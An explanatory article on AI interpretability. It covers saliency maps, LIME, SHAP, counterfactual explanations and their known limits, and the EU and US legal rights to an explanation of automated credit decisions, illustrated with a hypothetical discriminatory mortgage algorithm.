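# Inspectable AI systems: what interpretability can deliver, and whether to fund and require it

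## What makes an AI system inspectable?

An AI system is inspectable if people can examine and understand how it reaches its decisions. Ordinary software is usually inspectable, at least to the programmers who wrote it, because somebody chose each of its rules. Most current AI systems are not, because they are deep neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from data. Even the engineers who train them often cannot tell why a given input leads to a given output. Research on this problem is called interpretability or explainable AI. The problem matters outside the laboratory because these systems now help lenders judge applicants and doctors diagnose patients.

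Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a bank that uses a learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues the bank for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible, since the algorithm never receives the applicants' race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily. When investigators submit ten applicants whom human judges consider equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

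What the bank can find out next depends on the type of algorithm. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether the applicant's income exceeds a certain sum, and an auditor can follow one applicant's path down the branches to the refusal. The auditor may discover that the tree uses past addresses in poor districts, which stand in for race. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought it might prove nearly impossible to learn why, or even how, a complicated neural network judges applicants by race. The trial with ten applicants works equally well on both algorithms because it doesn't require looking inside them. It establishes that the bank treats people unequally but not why, so the bank can hardly tell what to fix.

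The contrast is slightly overstated. A decision tree with thousands of branches is also hard to read, and the pessimism about neural networks predates most of the current tools for examining them.

### Neural networks and language models

A neural network is a very long piece of arithmetic arranged in layers. Numbers go in at one end (an applicant's income and debts, say, or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph) and pass through units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a simple rule, for instance replacing a negative total with zero. For a neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the whole operation is:

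a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

Here w₁, w₂ and the constant b are numbers that the network learned in training; for simplicity, all such numbers count as weights. The result, a, is the neuron's activation. If the weights are 2 for income and −3 for debt, and the constant is 1, an applicant with an income of 0.6 and debts of 0.3, on some common scale, produces an activation of 1.3. If the debts rise to 0.9, the total falls to −0.5, so the activation is zero. The activation changed while the weights stayed the same. Likewise, a network of any size keeps its weights after training and computes its activations as it processes each input.

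Training sets a network's weights, starting from roughly random values. A procedure called gradient descent compares the network's output with the desired output, calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. After many repetitions the network performs its task, but no one has decided what any particular weight is for.

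A language model, the type of network behind chatbots, applies the same arithmetic to text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the steps. The system first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with an identification number. The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that can encode the token's possible meanings. Each layer adjusts these vectors based on the surrounding text, so the vector for "bat" may lose its connection with animals if "baseball" came earlier. The last layer assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training on enormous quantities of text consists mainly of predicting the next token, and further training teaches the model to follow instructions and give answers that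 people prefer.

### Why the numbers do not explain themselves

Anyone with a copy of a language model can print every weight and record every activation for any sentence. Biologists have nothing comparable for the brain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can also alter any part of the network at any moment and repeat the experiment exactly, yet still do not understand the system. They say this is because neural networks "aren't built; they're grown." Thomas Fel, who studies image models, made the same observation in an interview for Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*. He used "glass box" instead of the usual "black box" because the weights are visible, but nobody yet knows what they mean.

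The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between the problem an information-processing system solves, the procedure it uses to solve it, and the physical operations that carry out the procedure. For a neural network, we fully know the operations, which are multiplications and additions on a chip, and we roughly know the problem, because engineers chose the training objective. We lack a description of the procedure. Kästner and Crook (2024) note in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that programmers specify the number of layers and how the neurons connect, but the structure that solves the problem emerges in the weights during training.

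Large models are hard to inspect partly because they have billions of weights and partly because their units need not match human concepts. One much-cited neuron in an image model responded to both the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars, which looked like an arbitrary mixture. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, reinterpreted it as a detector of pointed objects, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. It also responds to cats' faces and pool tables. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that a neuron with one sensible meaning may do something else in combination with others. Many researchers suspect that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap, a hypothesis called superposition. Anyone with the model can measure this neuron's activations precisely, but researchers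 disagree about how to interpret them.

### Explanations, readable models and access

The most common response to an opaque model is to explain its decisions afterward, using a separate method. These post-hoc explanations can be pictures with the important regions highlighted or sentences giving reasons. An inherently interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree like the bank's, doesn't need a separate explanation because people can follow its decisions by reading the model itself.

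Post-hoc explanations can be correct and still leave out what matters. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the label as the decisive region correctly shows where the evidence lay, but it doesn't explain why the writing outweighed the fruit. Researchers learned why by studying the network itself, where they found neurons that respond to both an object and its written name.

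A worse failure is an explanation that sounds right but is wrong. As *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) recounts, Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished in 2020 between plausible explanations, which satisfy the people who read them, and faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. Suppose the bank's network rejects an applicant because of an old address, but an explanation tool reports that her debts are high for her income. She and the loan officer both find this convincing, and nothing in the wording reveals the error. A test that measured only plausibility would give the explanation a top score.

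Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define. Nobody can observe the model's procedure directly, so researchers test for its consequences, and the tests conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares several of these tests, including a pair first devised for text. In what follows, s(x) is the probability that the model assigns to its decision on input x, and R is the set of inputs that the explanation lists as important.

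- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept). Low is good: the named inputs are enough to produce the decision.
- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed). High is good: the decision collapses without them.

Suppose a model refuses a loan with probability 0.9 if the applicant has a recent default, heavy debts or both, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. An applicant has both, but the explanation lists only the default. With the default alone, the probability of refusal is still 0.9, so sufficiency is zero, a perfect score. Removing the default also leaves the probability at 0.9, because of the debts, so comprehensiveness is zero too, which is a poor score. The difference matters to the applicant, who could clear the default and be refused again. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the term "faithful" leaves such choices open and that they have to be made according to the explanation's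 purpose.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a stricter requirement. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, even if it reaches them differently, as two pupils can get the same product by different methods of multiplication. It is explanatorily faithful only if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. Explanatory faithfulness matters most for untested inputs, where an explanation that has so far given the same outputs as the model may give different ones.

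Methods also differ in the access they need. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, like the trial with ten mortgage applicants. White-box methods use its weights or activations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because its results show how the system actually behaves. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that white-box access lets auditors run stronger attacks on a model and interpret it more thoroughly. The two positions are compatible, since the first sets only a minimum. But *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that most interpretability methods need the weights and activations, which the companies with the most powerful models often keep private. Even complete white-box access doesn't guarantee understanding,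 so a bank that owns its neural network may still be unable to answer the court.

### Who inspects, and what they need to learn

Kästner and Crook treat opacity as relative, so a system is opaque to someone who lacks the knowledge of it they need for their own purposes. In *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), Tomsett, Braines and colleagues had already asked researchers to state who a system is interpretable to, and sorted the people involved with it into six roles. Most inspectors are one of four kinds, and the bank deals with all four.

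The person affected, here the rejected applicant, wants to know why she was refused so that she can contest the decision or get a better one next time. She needs the reasons that applied in her case, in ordinary words, and roughly what would have changed the result. A diagram of the network would not help her. American law already requires lenders to give their principal reasons for a refusal. Her interests can conflict with the lender's, because an applicant who knows exactly how the model scores applications may be able to game it.

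Operators, such as the loan officers and doctors who work with a system's output, must decide whether to rely on it in each case. A radiologist has to know whether a suggested diagnosis rests on clinically relevant signs, and Orgad and colleagues note that she cannot learn this from a list of activated pixels. Unfaithful explanations are especially harmful here because they can lead a clinician to accept a diagnosis on grounds that the model never used.

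Developers inspect a system to find the causes of its errors. If a network has learned to rely on an accidental pattern, such as addresses that correlate with race, the developer must find the pattern and remove it without damaging the rest of the network. A wrong explanation can lead them to change the wrong part. Developers normally have the weights and can use technical detail that would overwhelm other people, but a finding such as "layers 7 and 9 interact" still gives them little to act on.

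A regulator or outside auditor has to judge the system as a whole. Even a faithful explanation of one decision cannot show that a bank discriminates, because showing that requires a pattern across many applicants. The auditor may also review decisions years after the bank made them. Tomsett and colleagues observe that the bank must then have stored its decisions with their explanations, or be able to regenerate them exactly, which becomes expensive when the model keeps changing. The hardest task is proving a negative, such as that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. Orgad and colleagues regard this as largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public.

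Current practice serves these groups unequally. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) reported that many organisations spoke of giving users insight into their systems, but only their own developers used the methods. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on policy. It found that 53% of the builders said current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 49% of the policymakers and 28% of the end-users. These percentages are a rough guide, because the sample came from an online panel and personal contacts, and the survey covered far more than inspectability, including privacy notices and source citations. The survey also complicates the case for promoting inspectable systems on the public's behalf, since end-users cared most about whether an output was accurate,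 and builders were more likely to prioritise understanding how the system works.

### Two routes to inspectability

One route accepts opaque networks and tries to build better tools to examine them. Kästner and Crook recommend studying a trained network as biologists study an organism, by locating its working parts, disturbing them and watching what changes. An advantage of this approach is that the tools would apply to the systems people already use. But it assumes that humans can understand the procedures by which networks generalise, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They present this principle as a conjecture, and consider the project intractable if it is false.

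The other route is to design systems from the start so that people can read them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky asked for algorithms "transparent to inspection" as well as powerful, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that researchers should abandon post-hoc explanations in favour of inherently interpretable models. The explanation of such a model cannot misstate how it reaches its output, because the explanation is the computation itself. The applicant may still need someone to explain the model to her, and a readable model is useful to the bank only if it predicts defaults about as well as the network it replaces.

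## Can a decision be explained by scoring its inputs?

Most popular post-hoc methods produce input attributions, which score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For the rejected mortgage applicant, the inputs are her income, debts and past addresses. For an image model they are pixels, and for a language model they are words or tokens. The best-known methods are saliency maps, LIME and SHAP. Each gives precise numbers, but the numbers are easy to misread.

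### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the pixels to which a model's output is most sensitive. The simplest version uses the gradient, as training does, but applies it to the inputs instead of the weights. The score of each input xᵢ is the rate at which the output S changes when that input increases slightly:

score of input i = ∂S/∂xᵢ

Scoring inputs by their gradients works well for small changes but can miss large effects. Take the neuron described earlier, max(0, 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1). While it is active, the gradient is 2 for income and −3 for debt, which is a fair description. For the applicant with an income of 0.6 and debts of 0.9, the activation is zero and stays at zero when either input changes slightly. Both scores are therefore zero, even though her debts switched the neuron off.

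A method called Integrated Gradients avoids this by comparing the input with a baseline that represents missing information, such as a black image or an applicant with no income and no debts. It averages the gradient over the straight path from the baseline to the actual input:

score of input i = (xᵢ − baselineᵢ) × average gradient along the path

The neuron is active for the first two thirds of the path to the indebted applicant. Income therefore scores 0.6 × 2 × ⅔ = 0.8, and debt scores 0.9 × (−3) × ⅔ = −1.8. The scores add up to −1, which equals her output (0) minus the baseline's output (1). This property is called completeness. A different baseline would give different scores, and nothing in the model determines which baseline is right.

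### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which needs only a model's inputs and outputs. To explain how a model classified a text, the program makes thousands of copies with random words deleted and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, in which only a few words may have a weight. Those weights are the explanation. With images, the program greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

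Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, z runs over the altered copies, π(z) is larger for copies that are closer to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models simple enough that they knew which words, at most ten, mattered to each decision. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. They also named two limits. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of patches can explain the label, because the tone is in all of them. And if a model behaves very irregularly even on inputs close to the one being explained, no weighted sum will fit its behavior there.

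### SHAP and the Shapley value

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method, SHAP, from game theory. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members according to what each one adds. In SHAP the inputs are the team and the model's output is the earnings. Suppose a bank's model produces these credit scores:

| The applicant has | Credit score |
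|---|---|
| neither good income nor low debt | 10 |
| good income alone | 30 |
| low debt alone | 20 |
| both | 60 |

An applicant with both has 50 points more than an applicant with neither, and the question is how to divide them. If income comes first, it adds 20 points (from 10 to 30), and low debt then adds 30. If low debt comes first, it adds 10 points, and income then adds 40 (from 20 to 60). The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders, so income gets (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 and low debt gets (10 + 30) / 2 = 20. For any number of inputs the formula is:

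φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S runs over every group of inputs that leaves out input i, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the model's output given only the inputs in S. The last bracket is how much the output changes when input i is added to the group. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, both fractions are ½.

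Lundberg and Lee proved that, among scores that sum to explain an output, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the scores add up to the output, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score never falls if the model changes so that the input contributes more. Calculating the values exactly quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added, since 20 inputs form more than a million groups. But Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME yields the same values if it weights the altered copies in a particular way, so LIME can be used to estimate them.

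Most models cannot run with an input missing, so calculating v(S) requires a rule for handling missing inputs, which the proof does not specify. Lundberg and Lee used the model's average output given the known inputs, and usually estimated it by drawing the missing values from other people's data as if the inputs were independent. That can create applicants who could hardly exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the proof makes SHAP unique only once this rule is chosen, and that the choice affects the scores.

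### Why a score is not advice

The 30 points for income are an average. A good income would add 20 points for an applicant with high debt and 40 for one with low debt, so no applicant in the example would gain 30.

An applicant with low debt but without a good income scores 20, and a good income would raise her score by 40. If the bank compares her with an applicant who has neither advantage, SHAP gives low debt 10 points and income zero, because her income is the same as the baseline's. If the bank compares her instead with a pool containing equal numbers of all four kinds of applicant, income gets −17.5. The model and the applicant are the same in both cases, and neither figure is close to 40. SHAP correctly divides the difference between her score and a baseline, but that division doesn't tell her what she wants to know, which is how her score would change if she changed something.

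Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their result covers every method that is complete and linear, which includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that when a model simply adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get on its own. The theorem has two assumptions:

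- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in one way near the applicant and in almost any other way further off. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, whereas models that only add up weighted inputs do not.

A model with one input shows the idea of the proof. Suppose two banks score applicants on income alone, and both models give 10 for no income and 60 for $40,000. Completeness requires the attribution to be 50 in both cases. But the first model's score may still be rising at $40,000, while the second model's score peaked at $35,000 and is now falling. A slightly higher income would then raise one score and lower the other, even though the attributions are the same. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such pairs always exist under their assumptions.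 If someone uses only the attribution to judge whether the output rises or falls, their guaranteed chances of recognising a rising model and of recognising a falling one add up to at most 1, the same total as tossing a coin.

A guarantee has to hold in the worst case, and attributions might do better on real models. So Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables (including one of credit approvals) and three of images. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions had predicted the effect on the model's output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was near chance on images.

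The finding matters because people do draw such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. They recommend the cruder method of changing the input and running the model again to see how the output changes. For ten inputs and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculated that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of real sensitivities with no false alarms. A bank with its own model can do that many runs.

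### Do the scores depend on the model?

An attribution should at least change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, until nothing the networks had learned remained. After each step they compared the new saliency map with the original. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels with over 95% accuracy. On new images these networks did no better than guessing.

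Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at a late layer to highlight broad regions. Guided BackProp, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps, and those of a hybrid with GradCAM, did not change however much of the network the researchers had destroyed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. Even a map that outlined the bird well could not help a developer find a fault in the network.

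Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. When the comparison took account of plus and minus signs, the correlation between the old and new scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Yet the outline of the bird remained visible through many steps of randomization, because the method multiplies the gradient by the image. Someone judging by eye could mistake the map of a randomized network for a real explanation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), a follow-up, found that all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights. Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights, which is a much weaker property than faithfulness.

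### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods that score a decision's inputs at work. Twenty-one of them had often seen methods disagree about the same decision. One had seen an applicant's bankruptcy count towards a refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

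The researchers then ran six methods (LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients) on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was worse on news articles, where two methods' lists of the eleven most important words usually had fewer than a tenth of the words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

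Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. For the neuron that debt had switched off, the plain gradient gives zero for both inputs and Integrated Gradients gives 0.8 and −1.8, and both are correct by their own definitions. But a loan officer sees a ranked list with no definition. When Krishna and colleagues asked data scientists to choose between conflicting explanations, most followed a personal rule of thumb or didn't know how to choose. People who control a model can also manipulate such explanations.

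### Counterfactual explanations

The main alternative is to describe a change that would have reversed the decision, as in "you would have been approved if your income had been $5,000 higher". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed these counterfactual explanations for automated decisions, to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one in future. To find one, a program searches for the altered input x′ that is closest to the real input x and gets the desired result:

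minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = approved

where d measures the distance between the two.

Suppose the bank in the example approves anyone who scores at least 50. The applicant who has only low debt learns that a good income would have got her approved. An applicant with neither advantage learns that she needs both, because either one alone leaves her at 30 or below. The bank can check each statement by running the altered application through the model, without looking at its weights. This is the kind of direct test that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, applied to one decision.

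The weak point is the distance d. Someone has to decide whether paying off $3,000 of debt is a smaller change than staying a year longer in a job, because the model does not determine this. A careless choice can produce useless advice, such as being ten years younger. Changing one input can also change another. If the applicant changes jobs to earn more, her time with her current employer restarts from zero, which may count against her in the model. The statement also holds only for the model used to refuse her, which the bank may have replaced by the time she applies again.

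For an auditor, the more serious limit is that many counterfactuals can be true at once. If either a higher income or a different past address would have reversed the refusal, the bank can mention the income and omit the address. The applicant then gets accurate, usable advice but no hint of possible discrimination.

### Language models

These methods are easy to run on a language model. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library with ten of them, including LIME and SHAP, and most explanations take seconds. When the model only sorts text into categories, the explanation reads much as it does for other classifiers. In one example, the word "thrilled" gets most of the credit for the label "joy".

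Scoring inputs is harder for text generation because the model produces one token at a time, and each token becomes an input for the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Integrated Gradients attributes "noir" mainly to "Le chien est", because the words the model has just written help to predict the next one. If the researcher holds those words fixed and scores only the prompt, the credit goes to "black". Both results are correct, but someone who wants to know where the meaning came from needs the second. In a test with 120 factual questions, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question 25%. A developer investigating a false statement in a summary could easily conclude from such figures, without justification, that the source document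 played little part.

The theory is also less developed for open-ended answers. SHAP divides a single number, such as a credit score, among the inputs, but an open-ended answer is not a number. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) reports finding no well-founded theory of Shapley values for this case. Researchers can apply SHAP to the probability of a particular answer instead, but then they are explaining why that exact wording was likely.

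It is also unclear which method is most faithful. The usual tests are sufficiency and comprehensiveness, applied to words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found a flaw in a popular version of these tests, in which a word's score sets its chance of staying in the text. A method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text, so it can score higher on the test without being more faithful. Huang and Chan made every method keep the same expected share of words and repeated the comparison on Llama and Mistral models. Their own method did well on comprehensiveness, but no method came out ahead on sufficiency.

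Another common picture shows attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on other tokens when it processes each one. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) shuffled the tokens' vectors and added noise to the attention calculation, but the maps still seemed to show sensible relations between words, a failure similar to that of Guided BackProp. They attribute this failure to the deeper layers, where each position holds a mixture of many tokens, so a line between two words on the map may not represent a connection between those words.

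Gradient methods require access to a model's weights, so outsiders cannot use them on models whose weights are private. For these models, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) proposes training a smaller model on the prompts and responses, then using it to estimate which sentences of a prompt influenced a response. The estimates show associations in the smaller model, and only an experiment on the original model could establish that a sentence caused the response.

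Counterfactuals don't need weights, but "the smallest change" is hard to define for text, which can be edited in a practically unlimited number of ways. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) concludes that counterfactuals are unreliable when the language model itself is asked what change would have altered its answer. In one case, with data on house prices, a DeepSeek model calculated the smallest change perfectly but did not seem to take into account that it had to predict its own behaviour. Such errors are easy to detect, because anyone can submit the edited text and check whether the model's prediction changes, which is the criterion for faithfulness used in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026).

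### What attributions are good for

Attributions have a good record of exposing accidental patterns that a model has learned. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on test messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them about atheism. On ordinary websites about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. A version trained without many of these words reached 69.0% on the websites but scored only 88.6% on the original test, so a developer who relied on test accuracy would have chosen the worse model.

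In another experiment they deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. After LIME highlighted the snow, the number of students who suspected the classifier was relying on it rose from 12 to 25 of the 27. Both faults were easy to spot this way because a person can recognise a stray header word or a patch of snow at once. Poché and colleagues describe a case where highlighting doesn't reveal the fault. A developer wants to know why a model mislabels emotions, but the highlighted words look reasonable because the actual fault is that two data sources numbered the emotions differently.

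An attribution is therefore most useful for deciding what to test. If past addresses rank high in the explanations for applicants the bank refused, an auditor has a reason to change only those addresses and run the model again.

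## What explanations does the law require, and do they help people?

European and American law both entitle the rejected mortgage applicant to an explanation, but neither requires the bank to use a model that people can read. Four rules matter most:

| Rule | Who must explain | To whom | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 (EU) | the organisation that uses the person's data | the person affected | the logic of a fully automated decision |
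| AI Act, Article 13 (EU) | the supplier of a high-risk system | the organisation that uses it | how to interpret the system's output |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | the organisation that uses the system | the person affected | the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | the lender | the person refused credit | the principal reasons |

### The right to an explanation in European data law

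The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and seriously affect someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can give her own view, contest the result and demand that a human step in. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

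Lawyers disagreed for years about whether those words created a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known in the case as CK a €10-a-month contract because the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that heard her case, the score the company disclosed to her indicated very good credit.

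That court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true.

The EU judges held instead that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. But the company could not use complexity as an excuse for explaining nothing, and CK had to be able to understand which of her data it had used. For a credit profile, the judges added, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the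 result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation.

A post-hoc explanation can therefore satisfy the GDPR if it is faithful. The word "actually" means that a bank cannot tell an applicant her debts are too high when its network in fact relied on an old address. The bank must also make clear which data the system used, which makes it harder to pick a convenient counterfactual, such as a higher income, and not mention the address. The judges did not discuss SHAP or any other scoring method, but a list of SHAP scores would fit their suggestion poorly because it does not tell the applicant what would have changed the result.

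Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied access in such cases, but the Court of Justice ruled that such a blanket exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

Article 22 covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a bank might argue that the right doesn't apply because its loan officer made the decision. A 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA partly closed this gap. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to deal with someone. The law is less clear for a bank that calculates its own scores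 and has its staff review them.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses that fall into this category, such as hiring, marking exams, allocating public benefits and scoring people's credit. Annex I covers AI in products the EU already regulates, including medical devices.

Article 13, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires suppliers to make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent" for the people who operate it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The article does not define "sufficiently" or prescribe a type of model. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which implies that some lawful systems will have no such ability. Article 14 requires that human overseers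 can interpret the output correctly, taking into account the "interpretation tools and methods available", which leaves room for separate, post-hoc tools. Overseers must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, the current official text, an affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The article covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a system's output, so it can cover the loan officer's decision that the GDPR might not. However, it applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right, and only to systems listed in Annex III, except those that run critical infrastructure. A patient therefore has no right to an explanation under it if her doctor used a diagnostic program that counts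 as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

Opinions differ on how much Article 86 will achieve. According to an analysis published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, its practical effect will probably be limited, partly because the GDPR right overshadows it. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the article, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must let consumers challenge decisions effectively. The article's wording may not guarantee that. A bank could tell the applicant that its network supplied a risk score, that the officer followed it and that her debts were the main concern, without knowing how the network arrived at the score.

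Another weakness is that the main duties have been delayed. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), it postponed the main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I systems from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay covers Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 86, which is in a different chapter and has applied since 2 August 2026.

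For now, Article 86 may give applicants very little. The EU has postponed several provisions, including those that classify systems as high-risk. A transitional clause also exempts systems already in use before the new date, unless their design changes significantly after it. On a plain reading, a bank that installs a scoring model in 2026 and leaves it unchanged might owe no explanation under Article 86 even in 2028. Public authorities have a final deadline of August 2030. The GDPR right does not depend on these dates, so it remains the applicant's better option.

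### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law requires less detail but is more specific about lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race and sex, and requires them to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the reasons must be specific and include the principal ones, so a lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

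The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored and include every principal one. The lender must disclose even a factor that will puzzle the applicant, such as the age of her car, but need not explain how or why it counted against her. If past addresses were a principal reason for the refusals at Bostrom and Yudkowsky's imaginary bank, the notice would have to mention them, which would give the applicant a first hint of discrimination. The notice would not tell her how much any change would have helped.

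The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer lending, applied these rules to machine learning in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. The circular comes closer than any of the other rules to requiring a readable model, but it does not ban opaque ones. According to a footnote, post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, so lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

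That check matters because SHAP's results depend on the baseline used. In the earlier credit-score example, the same applicant's income scored zero against one baseline and −17.5 against another. The first result would leave the bank with no reason to put in the notice, while the second would make income the reason. The bank has to choose a sensible baseline before the software can produce a usable answer.

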